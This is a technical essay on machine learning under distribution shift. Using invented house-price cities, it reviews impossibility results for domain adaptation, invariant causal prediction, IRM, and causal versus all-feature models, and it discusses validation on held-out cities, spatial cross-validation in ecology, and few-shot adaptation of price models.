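Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can avoid the λ term without further assumptions. They considered three conditions: a small distance d, a small λ, and covariate shift, under which P(Y|X) is the same in the source and target distributions. A small d and a small λ are together enough for learning to succeed, but covariate shift with only one of them is not, whatever the algorithm and however much source data and unlabelled target data it gets.

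One of their constructions can be restated in terms of housing. Suppose every home in one town has an odd number of square metres and none sells within a month, while every home in another town has an even number and all sell within a month. The sizes interleave, so d is tiny. Covariate shift holds trivially because no size occurs in both towns, so none can have conflicting outcomes. Yet a cutoff rule learned in the first town is wrong about nearly every home in the second.

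Real datasets have the same weakness as this example. With dozens of features, hardly any two homes have identical values, so no data could contradict the assumption of covariate shift. The proof uses pairs of possible targets that have the same features and opposite outcomes. An algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so its errors on the two targets add up to 1, and it does no better than guessing on at least one target.

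These are worst cases. A developer can rule out the odd-and-even town by assuming that homes of 99 and 100 m² have similar prospects, as most people would. But Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data required can grow without limit as the number of possible cases grows. They also found settings in which most of that data can be unlabelled target cases, which are often cheap to collect.

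The impossibility paper also shows that reweighting can increase a model's error. Suppose a town's homes range evenly from 60 to 160 m², and all of them sell within a month except those between 130 and 150 m². The developer can only use rules of the form "yes below some cutoff, no above it". Ordinary training picks a cutoff of 130, which is wrong only for the largest 10% of homes. Suppose the target contains only homes of 150 to 160 m². Reweighting then counts only homes of that size, so the cutoff moves to 160 and the answer for every target home changes from no to yes. If these homes sell as quickly as they do in the source, the error falls from 100% to zero, but if they are hard to sell in the target, it rises from zero to 100%. The labelled sales and the target's floor areas are the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell which one she is in.

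### Using only the causes

A popular proposal is to assume something about how the outcome comes about. Suppose the dataset records every direct cause of Y, and the outcome follows

Y = f(causes, noise)

where f is the same everywhere and the noise has the same distribution everywhere, regardless of the causes. Then P(Y|causes) is the same in every domain, however much the causes themselves change. This turns the older idea of an invariant relation into a recipe for training: predict from the direct causes and leave out everything else.

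Nastl and Hardt summarized the guarantee behind this recipe in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). Under these conditions, the causal model has the lowest worst-case error over all interventions on the features, however large. But if the features change only mildly, a model that also uses other columns can be much more accurate.

Developers often don't know which features are causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed finding them by looking for invariance. Their method, invariant causal prediction, works roughly as follows:

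1. Collect data from several domains that differ in some way, but not in how the causes produce the outcome.
2. For every subset of the features, test whether its relation to the outcome is the same in all the domains.
3. Discard the subsets that fail.
4. Keep the features that appear in every surviving subset.

The true set of causes survives with high probability, so any feature common to all the survivors is probably a cause.

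Suppose homes in two towns sell for 3 × floor area on average, as in A, and homes in the second town are larger. The dataset records each home's floor area and the estate agent's fee, which is 2% of the price in the first town and 3% in the second.

| Features | First town | Second town | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Average price 300 | Average price 360 | Discard |
| Area | 3 × area | 3 × area | Keep |
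| Fee | 50 × fee | 33 × fee | Discard |
| Area and fee | 50 × fee | 33 × fee | Discard |

Floor area is the only predictor left. Ordinary training in the first town would have produced a model that relies on the agent's fee, which predicts the price exactly there. In a town where agents charge 1%, that model would price every home at half its value.

If the developer gives the method sales from A and B with floor area as the only feature, it rejects floor area, because the slope is 3 in one city and 6 in the other. She can then infer that a cause is missing or that the mechanism differs. If her training cities all happen to have the same land values, floor area passes the test, and she has no sign of a problem before the model fails in B. The mechanism may also differ in a new city, as Rosen's theory implies.

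The number of subsets is another difficulty, since 25 features have about 34 million. Images pose a separate problem because their features are pixels, which aren't sensible candidates for causes.

### Invariant risk minimization and the coloured digits

Arjovsky and his co-authors therefore proposed to learn an invariant representation instead of selecting columns. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), they demonstrated the method, known as IRM, on coloured versions of the MNIST digits. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the recipe:

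1. Label each digit 0 if it is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip a quarter of the labels at random.
3. Colour each digit red or green to match its final label, except in 20% of cases in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain.

A model that uses shape can be right 75% of the time in every domain, while one that uses colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the training domains but 10% in the test domain. When colour and shape disagree in the pooled training data, colour is right about 65% of the time, so a model with the lowest training error always follows colour and fails in the test domain.

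IRM looks for a representation of the input on which one final predictor is the best possible in every training domain at once. Shape meets this requirement, because it deserves 75% confidence in both. Colour doesn't, because it deserves 80% confidence in one and 90% in the other. The practical version, IRMv1, turns the requirement into a penalty. It multiplies all the model's outputs by a number w and checks, separately for each domain, whether moving w slightly away from 1 would reduce the error. Training then minimizes

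Σ over domains [error + penalty weight × (slope of the error in w, at w = 1)²]

A model that predicts from colour with 85% confidence incurs this penalty in both domains, because its predictions are not confident enough for one and too confident for the other.

The method can fail when an unstable feature happens to be equally reliable in every training domain. If colour were right 85% of the time in both, it would meet the requirement just as shape does. Changes in the reliability of two unstable features can also cancel out. Suppose the digit's colour is right 80% of the time in the first domain and 90% in the second, and each digit also has a coloured border that is right 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. A model that gives the two equal weight is equally reliable in both domains, so it meets the requirement, although a third domain could reverse both correlations. More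 training domains make such coincidences less likely. Nastl and Hardt cite work by Rosenfeld and colleagues that identified major failure cases and prompted several revised versions of IRM.

The practical penalty, IRMv1, is also only an approximation of the original requirement. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a flipped version of the task in which colour is the stable feature and shape the unstable one. The two versions are the same problem in theory, but IRMv1 failed more clearly on the flipped one, so the result also depends on which feature is easier for the network to process. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM did no better than ordinary training on another set of coloured digits, while removing the colour worked perfectly.

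A developer also has to choose the settings. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original experiment used a random search over 50 trials, which gave a penalty weight of about 91,257. The result of such a search depends on the data used to compare the trials. On held-out digits from the training domains, the colour rule scores 85% and the shape rule 75%, so the search would favour a penalty of zero. The search would find a good penalty if the developer used digits from the test domain, but that would mean using outcomes from the target.

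### Ordinary training catches up

In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, compared methods of this kind on image datasets, tuning each method with equal care. Nastl and Hardt report that no method systematically beat ordinary training (ERM). Gardner and colleagues found a similar result for tabular data in 2023.

That comparison is now six years old, and researchers have since tried to explain it. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that ERM does well when the training domains differ greatly from one another. They trained several methods on two versions of the coloured digits. In both, colour was right 90% of the time in the first training domain. In the second domain it was right 80% of the time in one version and 50% in the other. The table gives accuracy in the usual test domain, where colour is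 right 10% of the time:

| Method | Trained on 90% and 80% | Trained on 90% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| ERM on grey images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Both methods improved a lot when the training domains differed more. IRM did worse than ERM on the original version of the task, which IRM's inventors had used to demonstrate the method.

ERM pools the training data, so its result depends only on the mixture, not on differences between domains. For ERM, then, the explanation can't be quite right as stated. Training domains in which colour is right 100% and 70% of the time differ more than domains with 90% and 80%, but if they are equally large, they produce the same pool and the same model. In the experiment, colour's average reliability fell from 85% to 70%, below shape's 75%, so relying on colour did less to reduce training error. Zheng and Teng's regression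 example works the same way, because the misleading feature in their more varied dataset is also much noisier on average.

The practical advice to collect training data from places where the shortcut fails still holds in a weaker form. Zheng and Teng also prove that ERM finds an invariant model if the features include all the causes and the causal relation is linear and unaffected by anything unrecorded. They concede that few real situations meet these conditions, and all their experiments used synthetic data.

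They also suggest that λ is fairly small on the datasets where ERM does well. A small λ is plausible for many image collections, but not for floor areas in A and B.

### Each method assumes a particular kind of shift

Methods that transfer well under some shifts often fail under others. Kaur, Kiciman and Sharma (2023), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, attribute this to the constraint each method imposes on the model, such as a quantity that must be the same in every domain. They show that different data-generating processes call for different constraints, and prove that no method with a single fixed constraint can work well across all shifts.

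Termites make a good illustration. In the earlier example, the inspector's test worked equally well in two cities, but 10% of houses were infested in one and 1% in the other. Now take a second model, which ignores the test and flags every old house. Suppose that 20% of old houses and 2% of new ones have termites everywhere, but that half the houses are old in one city and a tenth in another. The pairs of numbers below are for the two cities:

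| Quantity | Test result | Age of the house |
|---|---|---|
| Share of infested houses that the model flags | 90% and 90% | 91% and 53% |
| Share of flagged houses that are infested | 50% and 8% | 20% and 20% |

Both models rely on a perfectly stable relation. A method that requires the first quantity to be constant would accept the test result and reject age. IRM requires something like the second, so it would accept age and reject the test result. The right choice depends on the direction of causation. Termites cause positive test results, whereas a house's age affects its chance of getting termites.

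Kaur and her colleagues built an algorithm that uses such facts to choose its constraints. In their experiments, it had the highest accuracy on new domains, and models trained with the wrong constraints were less accurate. They tested it on synthetic data and standard image benchmarks such as MNIST and Waterbirds, where researchers know or control how the misleading attribute relates to the label. A developer with real sales records would have to work out that relationship herself.

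### Sixteen tasks with causal and other features

If causal relations are more stable, a model restricted to causal features should transfer better than one that uses every feature. Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset contained several domains, so they could train models on some and test them on others.

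They sorted the features by consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. For diagnosing diabetes, these were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A broader group of "arguably causal" features added obesity, diet and exercise, which influence diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. "Anti-causal" features, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, are consequences of diabetes. The selections varied widely in size:

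| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each set of features, they trained a range of models, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They tuned each method over 50 trials and chose the best model by its accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.

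In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were more accurate than models with only causal features, both in the training domains and in new ones. Models with arguably causal features had accuracy in between. Accuracy fell at least as much from the training domains to new ones for the causal models as for the models with all the features. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains.

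On the eight tasks with enough training domains to run them, IRM and similar specialized causal methods typically performed like standard models trained on the causal or arguably causal features. Algorithms that search for causes automatically, including invariant causal prediction, either failed to run or chose features that did no better than the researchers' own selection. The findings also held when the researchers moved single features from one group to another.

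Some of the gap is unsurprising, because five columns out of 7,491 leave out most of what a hospital records about a patient, and the strict definition probably excluded some real causes, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge. But this can't explain the whole gap, since the arguably causal set for hospital mortality had 1,445 columns and still did worse than the full set.

A feature that is not a cause can also stand in for a cause that nobody recorded. In the invented cities A and B, the neighbours' average price per square metre does not affect a home's sale price, but it reflects the land value, so the model that used it was right on average in both cities.

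### The reply, and a change of sign

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, objected that the comparison did not test the theory. For three of the datasets with the largest gaps (income, public health insurance and voting), they examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. Many of the largest changes were for features labelled causal or arguably causal, including place of birth and race in the income dataset. The relation hardly changed for many of the other features.

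A causal mechanism is supposed to stay fixed, so Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that unrecorded variables interfered. But the mechanism itself may have differed between the places. For example, employers in two states may pay different amounts for the same qualifications.

They also ran a synthetic experiment with the formula

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature and r is a list of features that they call non-causal. In training, s was 1. In the test data it was either 1 or −1. A linear model with all the features won when s stayed at 1, and a model with only x won when s changed to −1.

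The formula also shows how large the change has to be. Suppose x and r are independent, and both b·r and the noise have a variance of 1. With plenty of training data, the expected squared errors are:

| Value of s in the test data | Only x | All features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 5 |

Using all the features is better as long as the effect of r keeps more than half its original strength. This fits Nastl and Hardt's synthetic experiments, in which causal features were best only under a strong shift.

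Oddly, the experiment's formula calculates y from r. If the formula is read as a mechanism, r is a cause of y whose effect changes between domains. The experiment therefore compares a stable feature with unstable ones, and the comparison doesn't depend on which of them are causes.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nastl and Hardt write that their findings don't contradict the theory, but suggest that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in tables like these. Machlanski and colleagues explain which assumptions failed in the three datasets they examined. The original result is still more useful to a developer. She would have to select causal features the same way, from expert knowledge and the columns she has, and this made predictions in new domains worse in all 16 attempts. The reply gives her a reason to drop a column if she expects its relation to the outcome to weaken by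 more than half or reverse, as with the estate agent's fee in a town where agents charge differently.

### Markov boundaries

Researchers have also recently tried choosing the columns in the outcome's Markov boundary, which consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Under standard assumptions, this is the smallest set of columns that contains all the table's information about the outcome.

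Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, tested the value of the Markov boundary on 3,450 synthetic tasks with 40 to 1,000 features each. When they gave a model only the features in the true boundary, its typical error fell by a median of 35% for ridge regression, 12% for TabPFN and 4% for XGBoost, which already ignores many useless features. The benefit comes from having fewer parameters to estimate. In a linear model with p features and n training examples, estimation adds about p/(n − p − 1) times the noise variance to the squared error. For n = 1,000, that is 25% of the noise variance with 200 features and 2% with 20.

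In practice, developers have to estimate the boundary, and this removed most of the benefit. One algorithm finished fewer than 10% of the tasks with 80 features and none with 100. The most reliable one still ran with 200 features, where its selections improved ridge regression in 98.9% of tasks but TabPFN in only 37.4%. Leaving out a feature that belongs to the boundary did much more damage than including a useless one, which is another reason to keep features when in doubt.

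Wan and colleagues did not test transfer, because they assumed the same causal graph for the training and test data. The boundary also includes effects of the outcome, and predictions that rely on these can fail when conditions change. Xu, Mameche and Vreeken (2026) demonstrated this in *Learning Causal Orderings for In-Context Tabular Prediction*, using a chain in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. TabPFN predicted Y accurately from X and Z but failed when they changed how Y produces Z. Their own model, TabOrder, which estimates the causal order of the columns and predicts each one only from earlier columns, ignored Z and stayed accurate.

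This protection increases error when the source and target don't differ. Suppose Y = X + noise and Z = Y + noise, where X and both noise terms have a variance of 1. If the model ignores Z, its best prediction of Y is X, with an expected squared error of 1. If it uses both, its best prediction is their average, with an error of 0.5. But if the target has Z = −Y + noise instead, the error of the average rises to 3.5, while the error from X alone stays at 1. To decide whether to use Z, the developer needs some idea of how likely such a reversal is, and data from the source alone can't provide it.

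## How to test and adapt a model for a new city

A developer with sales from many cities can find out how much prices change from one city to the next by leaving whole cities out of training and measuring the model's error in those cities.

Suppose she has sales from 21 cities where prices follow the formula from A and B. The average land value differs between cities, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Within each city, land values have a standard deviation of 0.3, as before. Her model learns a price per square metre for each training city and uses the average of these for any other city. If she splits the houses at random, every city appears in both the training and the test set, and the typical error for a 100 m² home is about 30. If she trains on 20 cities, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each city, the typical error is about 107. She should expect an error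 of about 30 for another home in one of the 21 cities and about 107 for a home in a new city.

### Twenty cities are twenty examples

Suppose the developer decides beforehand that the model fails in a city if its typical error there is above 15% of the price, and the model then passes in all 20 held-out cities. These cities count as 20 examples, however many houses they contain. If the model fails in a share p of all cities, the probability of 20 passes is (1 − p)²⁰. This probability drops to 5% when p is about 0.14, so the developer can be 95% confident that the model fails in less than about 14% of cities.

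That is a weak guarantee, even with no failures in 20 cities. With five cities the bound would be 45%, and getting it below 1% would take 299 cities without a failure. One failure among the 20 would raise the bound to about 22%. Counted this way, holding out Southwark gives a sample size of one.

The bound also holds only if the next city resembles a random draw from the list that the 20 cities came from. That may not be true, because cities with good public sales records may be larger or richer than the one where she wants to use the model. She also loses the guarantee if she repeatedly uses the held-out cities to choose between models, just as she would with held-out houses.

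A single test on data from new conditions can be misleading. In *Wild-Tab*, Kolesnikov (2023) trained neural networks to predict the power consumption of cargo ships, with data split by time and wind speed. On the final test data, networks trained in the ordinary way had an average error of 996 kilowatts in familiar conditions and 1,577 in unfamiliar ones, 58% higher. But on the validation data, their error was 1,002 in familiar conditions and 628 in unfamiliar ones. Someone with only the validation data would have concluded that the model did better in new conditions. On the other two datasets, simulated ships and weather forecasts, the test error rose by 6.6% and 28.6%.

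### The dispute over forest maps

Ecologists disagree about whether to hold out whole regions for testing. They train models on places where someone has measured the forest, then use satellite images and climate data to predict the rest of the map.

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used measurements of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries to model biomass, the weight of the trees per hectare. With randomly chosen test locations, R² was 0.53. When they grouped the locations into 44 clusters and held out whole clusters, R² fell to 0.14. The typical error was then 77.5 tonnes per hectare, hardly better than the 82 tonnes per hectare from always guessing the average.

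They then tested one location at a time, removing all training data within a certain distance of it. R² was 0.50 with nothing removed, about 0.15 at 50 km, and nearly zero beyond 100 km. A model given only the coordinates did about as well as one given all the satellite and climate variables, and those variables were enough to predict a location to within about 25 km. The model had apparently learned to infer the location from the variables and predict the biomass of nearby forest, much as a price model with a latitude column would predict nearby prices.

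In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021), Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues replied that a map's accuracy is its average error over the whole mapped area. Visiting randomly chosen locations in that area gives an unbiased estimate of this error. Some of those locations will be close to training locations, but that is no reason to exclude them, because many places on the map are too.

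One study compared ways of estimating a model's error by treating an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, which made it possible to calculate any model's actual error. The study drew 500 training locations, estimated the error in several ways, and repeated this 500 times. Random splits estimated the error almost correctly when the training locations were spread over the area, but underestimated it when the locations were clustered. Holding out regions overestimated the error in every case.

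The two groups are estimating different quantities. Suppose a map's average error is 30 close to the training locations and 100 far from them, and 90% of the map is close. The average error over the map is then 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 37. A random split of the training data gives about 30. Holding out regions gives about 100, which is far too high for the whole map but right for its remote parts. The African measurements came in dense clusters with large gaps between them, so by Wadoux and colleagues' own results, a random split was too optimistic there. Their claim that methods like Ploton's have no theoretical basis is too strong, at least for someone who wants to know the error in the gaps.

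*Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) proposes choosing how to split the data according to where people will use the model. One such method measures how far each place on the map is from the nearest training location. It then splits the training data so that the test locations are about as far from the remaining training locations as places on the map are from the full training set. The result resembles a random split if the training data cover the map evenly, and resembles holding out regions if the map is of a new region.

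A developer who has sales on most streets in city A and wants to value the remaining homes there can split the houses at random into training and test sets. If she wants to value homes in a new city, she should hold out entire cities for testing.

### Does the source score predict the target score?

Many developers have data from only one city, but they can still hope that the model that scores best there will also be the best elsewhere.

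The rebuilt image benchmarks gave some support to this, because models kept nearly the same order on them. Recht and colleagues, who published the benchmarks in 2019, found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but that each one-point gain on the old test set went with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new one. In 2021 Miller and colleagues reported similar straight-line relations for many other shifts, mostly in images, and named the pattern "accuracy on the line". They also found exceptions, including a task with tissue slides from a new hospital.

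*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 types of model on 15 yes-or-no tasks using tabular data, such as predicting a diabetes diagnosis or whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Accuracy on the source data and accuracy on the target data had a correlation of 0.81.

This correlation is of limited use to a developer. It covers all 15 tasks together, and some tasks may be easier than others in both places, which would produce a correlation even if source scores were useless for choosing a model within a task. The loss also varied widely between tasks. A well-tuned tree-based model lost 1.3 points when it predicted income in a new region and 34.5 points when it predicted students' answers in new schools. Gardner and colleagues could explain 99% of the variation in target accuracy once they also accounted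 for the change in how common each outcome was, but a developer usually needs target outcomes to know that change. In WhyShift, where conditional shift caused most of the large losses, source and target performance were only weakly correlated.

The price model shows why conditional shift can break the pattern. Take two worse models for A, one with a slope of 3.3 and the other with a slope of 2.7. For a 100 m² home, their typical errors are:

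| Model | In city A | In city B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × area | 42 | 331 |
| 3 × area | 30 | 301 |
| 3.3 × area | 42 | 272 |

The best model in A is not the best in B, and the two that tie in A differ by about 60 in B. In a city with cheaper land than A, those two would rank in the opposite order. The developer cannot tell from the sales in A which of these cities they will face.

### Estimating the error without outcomes

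A developer may have a list of homes in the new city but no prices. Several methods estimate a model's accuracy from such data. One uses the model's confidence. If a classifier is right for 80% of held-out source cases, the developer finds the confidence level that 80% of those cases exceed. If only 65% of the target cases exceed it, she estimates an accuracy of 65% there. Another method uses how often different models agree on the target cases.

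*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of this kind on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most of the methods ranked models well when the shift was a synthetic corruption, such as added noise or blur, but they generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations or a different way of collecting the data. Earlier papers had tested the methods mostly on synthetic corruptions, which made them look better than they were.

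ODP-Bench contains images and text but no tables. For the price model, we can show without an experiment that estimating the error from unlabeled data fails. Floor areas have the same distribution in both cities, so any method that receives only the model, the sales from A and the floor areas from B must estimate the same error for B as for A, about 30. The actual error is about 300.

Prediction intervals have the same limitation. In A, the interval 300 ± 59 contains the prices of 95% of 100 m² homes, but in B it contains practically none. Ge, Mukherjee and Fan (2024), in *Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift*, prove that their intervals cover about the intended share of target outcomes under either of two assumptions. One is covariate shift with a limit on q(x)/p(x), the weight used in importance weighting. The other is that some transformation turns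 the target's features into the source's, so that matching cases have the same distribution of outcomes. Neither assumption holds for these cities. Covariate shift fails because homes of the same size have different prices in A and B. The second assumption fails because a home in B costs as much on average as one twice its size in A, so the transformation would have to double the floor areas in B. Floor areas cover the same range in both cities, so the doubled areas would not match those in A.

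### What 25 sales buy

The developer can remove most of the model's error with 25 sale prices from B. She divides each price by the floor area and takes the average. Prices per square metre in B have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the average has a standard error of 0.3/√25 = 0.06. For a 100 m² home this is an error of 6, compared with 300 for the original model.

| Sales from B | Error in the average price of a 100 m² home | Typical error for one such home |
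|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 301 |
| 1 | 30 | 42 |
| 4 | 15 | 34 |
| 25 | 6 | 31 |
| 100 | 3 | 30 |

The first sale does most of the work, and after 25 there is little left to gain, because land values within B still vary.

The calculation assumes that the 25 sales are representative of B. If all of them are on one street where every home has the same land value, they provide only as much information as one sale. If they come from owners who accepted a company's offer because their land was worth less than average, the estimate for a 100 m² home will be about 576 instead of 600, and more sales of that kind will not correct it. The calculation also assumes that price is known to be proportional to area in B. A developer who also had to learn how price varies with area would need more sales.

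Sales from other cities can still help when local ones are scarce. Let τ be the standard deviation of average prices per square metre between cities, σ the standard deviation within a city, and n the number of local sales. If all these values follow bell curves, the best estimate gives the local average a weight of

τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

and gives the rest to the average of the other cities. In the example with 21 cities, τ is 1 and σ is 0.3, so even a single local sale gets a weight of 92%. If cities differed by only 0.1, a single sale would get 10% and 25 sales would get 74%. The developer needs data from many cities to estimate τ, which is another reason to collect them.

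### Adapting real price models

The network by Guo and colleagues, which reuses its description of flats and retrains only the part that handles location, needed far more than 25 sales. They chose a fixed number of listings from each residential community in the target city, and a city has many communities. The table gives R² for networks first trained on Beijing:

| Target city | Smallest local sample | Largest local sample | All local listings, no transfer |
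|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan | 0.558 (4,400 listings) | 0.784 (13,200) | 0.744 (47,124) |
| Qingdao | 0.624 (5,790) | 0.836 (17,370) | 0.828 (67,611) |
| Hohhot | 0.459 (420) | 0.547 (1,260) | 0.523 (5,048) |
| Baotou | 0.424 (550) | 0.513 (1,650) | 0.473 (8,652) |

The smallest samples gave worse results than full local training in all four cities, and much worse results in Jinan and Qingdao. The largest samples gave slightly better results than full local training, but the test sets were not identical, so the small differences may not mean much.

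*Meta-Transfer Learning Powered Temporal Graph Networks for Cross-City Real Estate Appraisal* makes the comparison that Guo and colleagues left out, with and without transfer on the same small number of local sales. Its target cities are Mianyang, Shaoxing and Zhuhai. A plain neural network either learned from local sales alone or first trained on larger cities. The paper's own system, MetaTransfer, also learns how prices in neighbouring communities relate to one another, and gives less weight to sales from other cities that don't help in the target. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the price:

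| City | Local sales | Plain network, local only | Plain network, pretrained elsewhere | MetaTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mianyang | 20 | 23.7% | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Mianyang | 500 | 14.6% | 13.7% | 10.6% |
| Shaoxing | 20 | 23.8% | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| Shaoxing | 500 | 18.2% | 16.4% | 13.8% |
| Zhuhai | 20 | 45.1% | 33.8% | 18.3% |
| Zhuhai | 500 | 14.6% | 16.3% | 10.5% |

With 20 local sales, pretraining on other cities helped in every city tested. With 500 local sales, it made the plain network worse in Zhuhai, as one would expect if other cities' prices are a poor guide once there are enough local ones. MetaTransfer did best throughout. With only 20 sales from Shaoxing, it was more accurate than all six local-only methods were with 500. In Mianyang, it nearly matched the best of those methods under the same comparison.

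The 20 sales were the earliest in each city rather than a random sample, and the models were tested on all the later ones, so part of the error comes from changes over time. MetaTransfer may also have had more local information than those 20 sales, because it is designed to update its summary of a community with each new sale there, including the price. When the researchers hid past prices in the source cities during training, accuracy fell more than when they hid the attributes of the homes or of the communities. So the most useful thing to transfer was a way of using local prices, which doesn't help in a city with no known sale prices.

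### Writing the table out as text

Language models are trained on a lot of text about places, and some of that knowledge might make up for columns missing from the data. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on census data in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They wrote out each row as sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]", used a language model to turn the text into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and trained a small neural network to predict the outcome from those numbers. The tasks were to predict income, residential mobility and public health insurance. For each task, they tried 2,550 pairs of American states, training on data from one state and testing on data from the other.

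Without further training on the target, using the embeddings instead of ordinary columns raised the network's macro F1 score by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 for mobility on the 500 pairs with the strongest conditional shift, but lowered it for health insurance. Macro F1 accounts for both false positives and false negatives and gives the two outcomes equal weight.

Further training on data from 32 people in the target state raised the health insurance score by 5.4 points on the 500 hardest pairs, and by 1.2 points on average over all pairs. The gain was largest where the relation between features and outcome had changed most. It was modest compared with the gain in the invented cities, where a few sales removed nearly all of the avoidable error. A network with thousands of inputs has much more to learn than the invented-city model, which only had to learn one price per square metre.

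Zeng and colleagues used another 32 people from the target data to choose the settings, so the method used 64 in total. They also tried using all 64 to choose the settings. Splitting them was clearly better for mobility and health insurance, and made little difference for income. Adding a description of each state's economy from Wikipedia improved some results and worsened others.

Pretrained models for tables can take new rows as input without retraining, which could make them better suited to this. Zeng and colleagues tested an early version of TabPFN, which did worse than their adapted networks. But they gave it 1,024 rows from the source and none from the target, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would use 25 sales from B. They also didn't test the later TabPFN v2, whose performance fell substantially under conditional shift in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

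### When to decline to predict

An average error for a whole map or city may hide places where the model is useless. Meyer and Pebesma (2022) therefore ask, in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, whether prediction quality can be assessed locally as well as globally.

A developer can have the model decline to predict for any case too far from the training data. She puts the features on a common scale and measures the distance from each new case to the nearest training case. She can choose the maximum distance by measuring how error grows with distance in held-out data. Ploton and colleagues did much of this for the African forests. They used the relation between distance and R² to map how well the model should perform at each location, and a user could leave blank every area more than 50 km from a measured forest.

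The check works well if error depends mainly on distance. If floor area is the only feature, the check has the same weakness as OOD detection, because it rejects the 300 m² villa in A and accepts the homes in B. Rejecting the villa is at least reasonable, since the developer has no evidence about homes of that size. But no limit on distance would reject the homes in B without also rejecting ordinary homes in A.

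Adding geographic distance would help, since every home in B is far from A. Linnenbrink and colleagues make a similar argument for ecology. A new region may follow different relationships even if its recorded features look familiar, so physical distance can warn of causes that nobody recorded. But distance is a crude warning, because a check based on it would also reject a distant city with the same prices as A and accept a neighbouring town with much higher property taxes.

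Only outcomes can show whether the relation has changed. After four representative sales in B, the developer would find that homes sell for about 3 more per square metre than predicted, with a standard error of 0.15. She should therefore wait for a few local sales before releasing predictions in a new city, even if every home there passes the distance check.
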